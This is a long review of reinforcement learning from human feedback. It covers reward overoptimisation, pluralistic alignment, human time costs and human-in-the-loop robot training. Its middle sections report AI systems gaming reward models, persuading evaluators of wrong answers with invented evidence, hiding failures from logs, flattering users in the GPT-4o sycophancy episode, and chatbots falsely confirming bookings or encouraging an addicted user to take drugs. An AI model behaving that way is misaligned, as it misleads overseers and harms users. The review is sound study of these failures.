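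In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without group information. A distortion of 1.08 means that the best single choice for that group would have been worth 8 per cent more than what its members got. The gain depends on group membership being informative about taste. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if the two are unrelated, the worst case is no better than with one policy for all. The system also has to know each user's groups, which for the Pell Grant would mean knowing a family's income.

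*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) starts from a proof that a single reward cannot align a model with sufficiently diverse preferences. It therefore trains the policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. With the groups of sixty and forty, answer A is worth 0 to the worse-off group and B is worth 0.5, so this objective correctly picks B. It would still pick B if the smaller group were only one person in a hundred, although A would then have the higher average (0.594 compared with 0.504).

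Finding the worst-off group also requires a common scale. Comparisons determine each group's reward only up to an added constant, so adding 1 to every score for one group fits the comparisons equally well but can change which group looks worst off. The designer has to set each group's zero point by some other means, and that choice can decide whose interests the policy protects.

### Getting people to notice

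Methods that only reorganise votes cannot recover a difference that nobody saw. Asking the same question again doesn't help either, because a person who sees no difference may answer at random both times, just like a person for whom the two answers really are equal.

Xing suggests recording how long people take to choose. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the true difference in closeness was known. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about the direction and size of the difference together, but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

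Annotation platforms often record response times, so using them would add little expense. However, judging angles is much simpler than judging a long answer, where a quick choice may mean that the difference was obvious or that the person hardly read the text. Xing therefore also proposes experiments that give annotators more time, more information or help from an AI system, to see which makes hidden differences show up in the votes.

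## What happens when an agent is trained hard on human approval?

Reward models contain errors because they are trained on limited comparisons made by people who overlook things. An error about a rare kind of answer does little harm while the model only ranks ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning makes such errors matter because it searches for whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly by mistake. *Overoptimisation* occurs when the score keeps rising while the behaviour people want stops improving or gets worse.

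### How a rare mistake becomes a habit

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. The starting model gives a good answer (true quality 0.9) 49 per cent of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49 per cent and a bad one (0.4) 2 per cent. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. If this feature is 0.1 for the first two answers and 1 for the bad one, the scores are 0.58, 0.40 and 0.64, so the bad answer scores highest.

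Nobody would notice this from the starting model's output. The reward model correctly ranks two different answers drawn from that model 92 per cent of the time, because the bad answer hardly ever appears. The table shows how the best policy changes as the penalty β for moving away from the starting policy gets weaker.

| Penalty | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average score | Average quality |
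|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 81% | 13% | 6% | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| β = 0.02 | 55% | 0% | 45% | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| β = 0.01 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.64 | 0.43 |

At first, training replaces mediocre answers with good ones, and quality rises with the score. Once the mediocre answers are gone, the agent can raise its score only by giving answers that people overrate more often.

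Collecting more comparisons of the starting model's answers may not solve this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat it as distribution shift, where the reward model is trained on one policy's answers but is used to score another's. If the reward model cannot represent people's judgements exactly, the best fit puts its errors on answers the starting policy rarely gives. Even with unlimited data, that fit can be wrong for the answers the agent gives later.

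### The curve and its peak

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect without paying for human labels. They used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score, the *gold* reward, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold reward.

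It rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward fitted the curve

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The slope of this curve is a − b log d − b, which is zero at

d* = exp(a/b − 1)

The gain at this peak is b × d*. It falls back to zero when log d equals a/b, at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times the divergence. For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 at a divergence of 20 and returns to zero at a divergence of 148. If a better reward model reduces b to 0.3, the peak moves out to a divergence of 106 and the gain there rises to 3.1. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller b, while a hardly changed.

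They also tested *best-of-n sampling*, in which a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Here the curve was d(a − bd), which peaks at d = a/(2b). They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Training reward models on more comparisons helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. The larger of two language models gained less from the training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

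Random error alone would not normally produce the fall. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better than average, so a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to errors that appear outside the training data. For instance, longer answers may have been better among those that people compared, and the reward model keeps rewarding length when extra words no longer help.

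The shape of the curve therefore depends on where the errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four possible shapes for methods that select among finished answers: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

### Does the pattern hold in newer tests?

The scaling formula for reward model overoptimisation also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's choices as a substitute for the gold reward and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes overoptimisation as consistent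 across training methods and model sizes.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found that a model trained on rubric scores can keep raising those scores while a stronger judge rates it lower. A cheap AI judge supplied the training scores. A stronger one, which cost about 20 times as much, graded the model every 20 steps on questions from a different source. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

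A test on legal reasoning shows an earlier decline. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the training reward rose between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50 to 33 per cent. By the end of training, 141 of 320 held-out examples had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal phrasing.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given number of comparisons can take an agent. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, they prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

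√(min(log M, K))

A developer who lets the policy move further should collect far more data, because the distance it moves, K, should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Tests of this used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain closely followed the square root of log M, which explained 99 per cent of the variation for the smallest reward model. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40 per cent. These results come from selecting or reweighting finished answers, not from training a policy.

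In all these experiments except the legal test, the standard of truth was another AI model, which the reward model was trained to imitate. Those experiments therefore show the effects of imperfect imitation but, as Gao and colleagues point out, leave out the errors of the model being imitated.

### When people approve of wrong answers

If a reward model overrates an answer that people would reject, new human feedback will expose the error. But if people overrate the answer too, their feedback will confirm the error. Gao and colleagues mention an early example from Christiano and colleagues, in which a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

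Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with language models and human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people with experience of reading tasks had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The false positive rate in the table is how often evaluators accepted a wrong output, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

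| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some wrong programs passed every test the evaluators thought of. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they were not trying less hard.

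In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the program cut the passages so short during training that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions no longer had enough information to answer. The reward models were never given the passages. The language model usually couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't penalise wrong answers, so the main thing left to learn was how to sound right.

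Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the first setting in the table. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether the remaining wrong answers would still have been more convincing. They also did not retrain the programming model, although about a third of its problem descriptions had been cut short too.

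The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It better supports the narrower claim that training makes wrong answers more persuasive when the source of the reward cannot check the facts.

### Teachers who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally models a teacher who sees only part of each episode, guesses the rest, and prefers the episode with the higher expected return given that guess. Standard RLHF does not account for this guess, so it trains the agent to maximise the return the teacher believes it achieved.

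Let J be a policy's true average return and J_obs the average return that the teacher believes in. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the teacher overestimates episodes, and E⁻ the average amount by which the teacher underestimates them.

Suppose an agent installs software and the teacher sees only the log. A success is worth 1, a failure reported in the log is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −1 because nobody repairs it. An honest agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time and reports its failures, so J and J_obs are both 0.8. A second agent succeeds equally often but suppresses all messages, so its true return J is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the teacher takes a silent log to mean a 95 per cent chance of success, the teacher values every episode at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, which is the second agent's J_obs. RLHF therefore favours the second agent. The teacher's average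 overestimate of this agent's return, E⁺, is 0.38, and the average underestimate, E⁻, is 0.08.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up some true return to make its good work visible. If a teacher values a silent success at only 0.6, an agent may produce a long log that lowers its true return by 0.2, because the teacher then credits it with 0.8.

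They prove that if the policy that is best by the teacher's beliefs is not truly the best, it must show at least one of these two faults relative to a truly optimal policy. This follows from the equation, because the chosen policy has a lower J but at least as high a J_obs, so either E⁺ is higher or E⁻ is lower. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the teacher. A designer who knows what the teacher saw and believed can correct for some of this, but sometimes several reward functions still fit the feedback equally well.

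The attention-limited votes in Xing's model have a similar effect, although there the evidence is on the screen.

### Users who are easy to influence

User feedback carries a further risk because the agent can change the person who scores it. Unlike a paid annotator, who judges the exchange from outside, a user rates a conversation they have just taken part in.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from users simulated by other language models. The chatbots reliably learned harmful ways to win approval. One told users that a booking had succeeded when it had not, and another encouraged a user with a history of addiction to take drugs.

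When only 2 per cent of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the conversation and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would see very little wrong. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

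The simulated users were designed to reward such behaviour, so the study shows what training can produce if easily influenced users exist, but does not measure how common they are. Chandna and colleagues are sceptical of the evidence on annotators, but accept that optimising for user feedback has already caused problems in deployed systems.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI described what went wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

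The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each of these other changes had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that, combined with the new signal, they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This is an informed diagnosis, but OpenAI published no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

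The usual checks did not stop the release. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small comparison test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive figures. Its release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. The comparison test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured what users liked, and so shared the bias of a reward that measured the same thing.

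OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the earlier version of the model. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let behaviour problems block a launch even without firm numbers, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said it would change how it uses feedback to emphasise long-term satisfaction.

### How well do the countermeasures work?

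**Staying near the starting policy** limits the damage, but it does not make the reward more accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward at a given divergence was the same with and without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A developer also has to know when to stop, and the reward model's own score can't show this. One practical way to tell is to check occasionally with a stronger judge, as Yang and colleagues did. Small divergences are not always safe, since the legal model's accuracy had already fallen by a third when its logged divergence was below 0.01.

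**Fresh labels** on the agent's current answers help more. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b × d × log k to the gain. By that formula, the gain peaks at k times the distance and is k times as high there, so the best gain from four rounds would be four times the best gain from one round.

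In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training with 1,000 newly labelled prompts in each, again using a gold model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence if each round restarted from the original policy. For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

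Keeping the old comparisons and adding the new ones worked best. Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly, because a policy that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover under the next. With this approach, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

Ackermann and colleagues try to get a similar benefit without new labels by retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce. On a summarisation task, this raised the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent. But the method also moves the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy, and in a separate test that change alone accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. The weights can't have been very uneven, since the researchers raised them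 to the power of 0.001, which means that a pair that had become a million times more likely would count only 1.4 per cent more.

**Ensembles** combine several reward models, on the theory that an answer which exploits one model's errors will not score well on all of them. In Wolf and colleagues' tests, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, both averaging and taking the lowest score came close to the results of pooling all the comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that answers still exploit errors in ensembles, though less than in single models, because the members often make the same mistakes.

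**Several reward signals** work only if they have different weaknesses and none dominates the others. GPT-4o's update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal, which appears to have made the model worse. Yang and colleagues had more success by randomly dropping some of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no criterion was rewarded every time. Dropping about half of them raised the largest model's average gold score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on science questions and from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on medical ones. The peak scores hardly changed, and the gold score still fell afterwards, though less steeply.

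The experiments on these countermeasures treat an AI judge's judgments as the truth, so they measure protection against the reward model's errors but not against human errors. Collecting fresh labels from evaluators who miss the same flaws could even train the agent to hide them better. The results were more encouraging when Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness. Accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

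## How much human time does training take, and what can people give besides scores?

Fresh labels help keep a reward model accurate, but the number of labels is a poor guide to how much human time they take. Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent three to five seconds on each comparison, so 700 comparisons took them under an hour. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) had 16 people each teach two agents to swing a simulated pendulum upright. They asked for only 40 or 48 comparisons per agent, yet each trial lasted between one and one and a half hours. At the contractors' pace, 96 comparisons would take five to eight minutes, so the participants presumably spent most of the time reading instructions and waiting for the agents to train between questions.

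Training a real robot includes waiting time for the operator, who has to watch the robot practise. For language models, people spend most of the time reading. OpenAI employed about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and the data for its reward model covered about 33,000 prompts, each with four to nine answers to rank. If ranking the answers to one prompt took five minutes, the whole set would have taken about 2,750 hours.

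| Task | What people gave | Time | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a simulated cart | 48 comparisons per agent | 1 to 1.5 hours per trial | 12, each teaching their own agents |
| Simulated maze games (GUIDE) | Continuous scores | 10 minutes of scoring | 50, each teaching their own agents |
| Inserting a memory card with a real arm | 20 to 30 demonstrations, then corrections | 1.5 hours of training | An operator |
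| Training InstructGPT's reward model | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 2,750 hours at an assumed 5 minutes per prompt | About 40 contractors |

Training the language model took by far the most human labour, but the labels shaped its answers to every kind of request, while the robot operator's time produced one skill at one workstation.

### Asking fewer questions

One way to save labels is to ask only about pairs whose answers would teach the reward model something. A program can train several reward models on the same answers and look for pairs on which they disagree. Suppose two models each predict the probability p that a person will prefer clip A. The expected information about which model is right is

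information = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

where H is the entropy in bits. If both models predict 0.5, the answer is as uncertain as a coin toss, but it cannot help to choose between them, and the formula gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If one predicts 0.95 and the other 0.05, it gives 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

In Wilde and colleagues' study with real participants, a robot's reward model learned more when the program chose its questions this way. Christiano and colleagues also picked the pairs on which their models disagreed most, but in tests with artificial feedback, this gave worse results on some tasks than picking pairs at random. Reward models may disagree most about strange behaviour that the agent has already abandoned, and feedback on that behaviour does little to improve the current policy.

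Another way is to prepare the agent before the first question. An untrained robot mostly twitches, so its early clips look alike and comparing them wastes people's time. PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel introduced in 2021, starts with a phase in which the agent gets reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. The first clips people see then show a range of behaviour. PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards of all stored experience whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can keep learning from old attempts. With this method, people taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used 900. Both were demonstrations with real people, but they used different learning algorithms, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the preparation.

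Muslimani and Taylor's method, sub-optimal data pre-training, also prepares the reward model, by training it on 50,000 steps of random behaviour that are all labelled with the lowest possible reward. The agent then practises briefly so that the first questions put to people are about other behaviour. Most of the labels are slightly wrong, but this does little harm if random behaviour earns close to the minimum. The method would suit the button-pressing arm poorly, because the arm's lowest reward is −1 and a random move often goes towards the button and earns up to 0.5.

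With simulated teachers, adding this step to four preference-learning algorithms on nine tasks significantly improved the final result or the speed of learning in 23 of 36 cases, and never significantly worsened either. In the study with 16 people, it did significantly better than PEBBLE on both pendulum tasks by at least one of the two measures, with equal numbers of questions. This is good evidence that the step also helps with human teachers, although 12 of the 16 had a background in AI or machine learning and the tasks were among the easiest available.

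Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms with people other than the authors. Of the studies with human participants, only 41 per cent included non-experts.

### Taking over from the robot

A person who sees a robot arm about to jam a plug against the edge of a socket can do more than mark it down. The best-known system built on such interventions is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Training runs as follows:

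1. The operator steers the arm through about ten attempts, which yields roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure in five minutes. A classifier trained on them then supplies the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise.
2. The operator performs the task 20 to 30 times, and the program keeps these demonstrations in a separate store.
3. The robot starts to practise. The learning algorithm draws half of its examples from the demonstrations and half from practice, so the human examples keep their weight as the robot's own attempts pile up.
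4. When the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with a three-dimensional mouse, corrects it and hands control back. The program adds the correction to both stores, and the robot's own actions only to the second.
5. As the robot improves, the operator steps in less often, and eventually not at all.

The algorithm learns action values from the reward, much as Q-learning does, rather than simply copying the corrections. The policy then moves towards the actions with the highest values. Because later rewards count for less, a quick success is worth more than a slow one, so the robot can end up faster than its teacher.

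The robots trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in every test attempt on every task, including fitting a timing belt with two arms. Each task usually had 100 attempts, and a perfect score on 100 attempts is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks and 6 hours for the belt. Policies trained to imitate people, in most cases with a similar amount of demonstration and correction, succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for reinforcement learning.

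Luo and colleagues also tested how much the corrections mattered. Without any human examples, the robot failed every time on all three tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it inserted a memory card in 48 per cent of attempts, never fitted a car dashboard, and always flipped an object in a pan. Corrections therefore seem to matter most when the arm has to keep adjusting to what it touches. They are impractical for very fast movements, such as whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, so the researchers used 30 demonstrations for that task instead.

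### What an intervention tells the agent

A correction shows the agent a better action, while a thumbs down leaves it to find one. Corrections also contain more information. Robot arms typically receive ten commands a second, so a two-second correction contains 20 movements, each with a direction and a size, compared with at most one bit from a thumbs up or down.

A takeover also lines up the jammed plug with the socket, which a thumbs down can't do, so the robot gathers its next experience in a position it might not have reached for hours. The timing of the takeover implies that the person disapproved of what the robot was doing just before.

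HIL-SERL uses the first two kinds of information but not the third. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds the third. It takes up to ten of the robot's actions (one second of movement) before each takeover and lowers their estimated values until, on average, they rank below the action that a policy learned from successful human attempts would have chosen. It also defines a region of actions close to what people have done. Inside this region, the robot may choose the action with the highest estimated value, with no penalty for departing from the human example.

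On five real tasks, ReF-HIL reached 90 per cent success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training and finished between 91.7 and 100 per cent. The value estimates learned from people helped most on the longest task, routing two cables, where removing both these estimates and the feedback from takeovers cut success from 95 to 46.7 per cent. The region helped less consistently, and removing it raised success at fitting a gear from 95 to 100 per cent.

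Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, use the outcome of a correction instead. In HIL-SERL, a success raises the values of earlier actions only gradually, because each action's value depends on the estimated value of the next one. Their algorithm trains the value estimate directly on the discounted return that followed the action. With γ = 0.97, an action taken 20 steps before success immediately gets a target of 0.54. The policy then compares its own action with a recorded one and imitates whichever has the higher value, so it stops imitating people once it performs better than they do.

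With this method, a real arm picked up a USB plug and inserted it with 99 per cent success after 30 minutes of training, while HIL-SERL needed about five hours to reach 100 per cent. The tenfold gap calls for some caution because both times refer to each method's best saved policy, so they do not show when HIL-SERL passed 90 or 95 per cent. In the accompanying simulations, the new method's training time excludes everything before its first saved policy, while HIL-SERL's includes all its recorded training. Wang and Wang have not yet published tests that separate the effects of their two changes. The ReF-HIL study also points out a weakness in the method. When an operator rescues the robot, the success that follows also raises the value of the mistakes that made the rescue necessary.

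### Corrections that vary

Operators are no more consistent with a mouse than raters are with a scale. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, measured how much people's corrections varied while an arm plugged in a phone charger, and found that the spread was about three times as large for the most variable joint as for the steadiest. They start from a large pre-trained model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A second model learns to predict how a person would correct each proposed movement, and how variable that correction would be for every joint. Training then keeps the average of

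(robot's action − predicted human action)² / σ²

over all joints and time steps below a limit, where σ is the predicted spread. If σ is three times as large for one joint as for another, the same deviation counts only a ninth as much. The robot therefore stays close to the person where people agree and can look for something better where they do not. Some of the variation may simply mean that a joint's exact angle is unimportant, in which case the extra freedom costs nothing.

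Across three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE succeeded 91.2 per cent of the time. An earlier method that trains on the raw corrections succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time with the same amount of robot data, though on the charger task it caught up, reaching 96.7 per cent, with about three times as much. People controlled the robot for 30.5 per cent of the training steps with BEE and 49 per cent with the earlier method. When the task was aligning a cloth, they still controlled it for 65 per cent of the steps with BEE.

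### One demonstration and no operator

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, replace the human operator with rules based on a single demonstration. Their system, AutoSERL, follows a moving window along the demonstrated path. If the gripper strays more than two centimetres from it, AutoSERL steers the gripper to the nearest point, unless that would mean moving backwards. If the gripper makes no progress near the target for 20 steps, AutoSERL moves it to a safe position and replays part of the demonstration. AutoSERL stops intervening after the first successful attempt with fewer than ten interventions. Without this stopping rule, a robot learning to open a drawer improved for a while and then got worse.

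AutoSERL reached 50 successes out of 50 on all six tasks. It was faster than HIL-SERL on three hanging tasks (25 to 35 minutes compared with 48 to 70), equally fast on two others and slightly slower at inserting a USB plug. These tasks suit the method, since the robot always started from the same place and already held the object. An engineer has to choose the safe positions and distances, and other distances worked less well in a test on one task. The researchers also still labelled successes by hand.

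The USB result raises a question about all these comparisons, because HIL-SERL's performance on similar tasks differs enormously between laboratories:

| Study | Task | Result for HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues (HIL-SERL) | Pick up a loose USB plug and insert it | 100% after 2.5 hours |
| Wang and Wang | Pick up a USB plug and insert it | 100% after about 5 hours |
| Liu and colleagues (AutoSERL) | Insert a USB plug already in the gripper, from a fixed start | 50 out of 50 after 6 minutes |
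| Luo and colleagues (ReF-HIL) | Pick up a mains plug and insert it in a power strip | 0% |

Some of this reflects the difficulty of the task, but hardware, settings and the operator's skill must also matter. HIL-SERL may also have had less time in the ReF-HIL study than in the original one. Wang and Wang's speed-up would be fivefold rather than tenfold if measured against the original 2.5 hours. The 2026 methods are probably faster, since they improve on HIL-SERL in several independent tests, but none of the ratios depends on the methods alone.

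### What the operator has to do

To intervene, a person must be able to do the task through the controls. Scoring does not require that ability, which is one of its main attractions. Someone intervening must also pay attention throughout. Liu and colleagues give fatigue, uneven reaction times and labour costs as their reasons for automating the job.

The length of a takeover also matters. Luo and colleagues found that HIL-SERL learned faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches to finish the task, especially early in training, because the algorithm then overestimates how much reward to expect and training can become unstable. Operators who find it easier to finish the task than to correct the robot will therefore tend to give worse training data.

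Even the success signal depends on people. A success classifier can fail when the lighting changes, so *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) updates it during training with the operator's confirmations. A missing confirmation does not prove that the attempt failed, since the operator may have been slow or distracted. If an operator confirms 90 per cent of successes in good light and 60 per cent in poor light, counting silence as failure would make equally good attempts look worse in poor light. *EvoHIL* treats silence as only weak evidence of failure. It also never uses the classifier's own guesses as examples of success, because a confident mistake could then train the classifier to make more.

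### Six kinds of feedback compared

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, ran the broadest comparison, across ten simulated environments. A program that knew the true reward produced six kinds of feedback:

- ratings of a clip from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations, which the reward model learned to prefer to random behaviour
- corrections, which it learned to prefer to the clip they improved on
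- descriptions, which gave a value to a whole group of similar situations and actions
- comparisons of two such groups.

When the feedback contained no errors, the two kinds of feedback based on groups generally trained the best agents, though demonstrations did best on a swimming task. Other types matched or beat ordinary comparisons in many environments. When Metz and colleagues added noise, reward models trained on descriptions lost little accuracy, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more. A reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to how well the agent performed. On a humanoid walking task, agents trained on demonstrations came close to expert performance, although the learned reward barely resembled the true one.

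Averaging the six reward models did as well as the best single feedback type for a simulated cheetah, but no better than the average single type for a two-legged walker.

The ranking of feedback types is weak evidence about which type to ask people for. Each data set held 10,000 clips or groups, but the time a person would need to produce one varies by type. At three to five seconds per answer, 10,000 comparisons would take between 8 and 14 hours, and 10,000 expert demonstrations would take far longer. Descriptions also had an advantage because the program gave each group its average true reward, which is much more direct than a judgment of a 50-step clip. A person would have to put a number on something like "front leg bent, body leaning forward" without seeing where it led. The study does show that comparisons are not inherently better training data, so their popularity has to rest on how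 easy they are for people.

### Written reasons, rubrics and AI judges

People usually have a reason for preferring one chatbot answer to another, but recording only their choice loses that reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses written reasons to train AI judges, which are language models that criticise two answers and then pick the better one. Developers usually reward such a judge for correct picks, but with only two options, it can be right by luck or for a bad reason. This rarely happens in mathematics, because a faulty argument seldom leads to the right number.

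Wang and colleagues found that when a judge picked correctly, its criticism failed to match a human expert's in 26 per cent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a smaller specialised judge. These figures probably overstate the problem a little, since a judge that noticed a real flaw the expert had missed would also count as wrong.

Their remedy gives the judge a reward of 1 for a correct pick, plus a bonus if its main points also match the person's. An F1 score measures the match by balancing the share of the judge's points that the person made against the share of the person's points that the judge found. If a person makes two points and the judge makes three, including both of those, the shares are 2/3 and 1, so the F1 score is 0.8, above the 0.5 threshold for the bonus. If only one point matches, the score is 0.4 and the judge gets no bonus.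 Rewarding only the second share would encourage the judge to list as many complaints as possible.

Two small judges trained this way picked more accurately than judges trained on picks alone. Written criticism is expensive, so Wang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the bonus for comparisons that had none. This worked about as well as having human criticism for every comparison.

A smaller test shows why the human text helps. On a small sample of 49 critiques that the researchers had checked by hand, GPT-5 mini judged correctly whether the criticism was sound 49 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when it could compare the main points with a person's. The method still inherits the person's blind spots, because it rewards the judge for noticing what the person noticed.

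AI judges can also replace human comparisons entirely. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee and colleagues trained one summarising model on a language model's choices and another on people's. Human evaluators preferred their summaries to the starting model's at nearly the same rate, 71 and 73 per cent of the time respectively. Using an AI judge saves a great deal of human time, but it leaves training highly exposed to the judge's systematic mistakes. Forty annotators with different habits partly cancel out one another's errors, whereas a judge biased towards confident prose applies that bias to every answer, and the policy will learn to exploit it.

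Rubrics move the human work earlier. An expert writes down what a good answer must contain, and an AI judge checks each answer against the list. This makes the standard visible and easy to correct, and it suits subjects such as medicine, where one careful list can be used to check thousands of answers. But an answer gets no credit for anything the expert left out. Yang and colleagues' medical test also showed that the judge can still make errors when it has a list.

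### Choosing a signal

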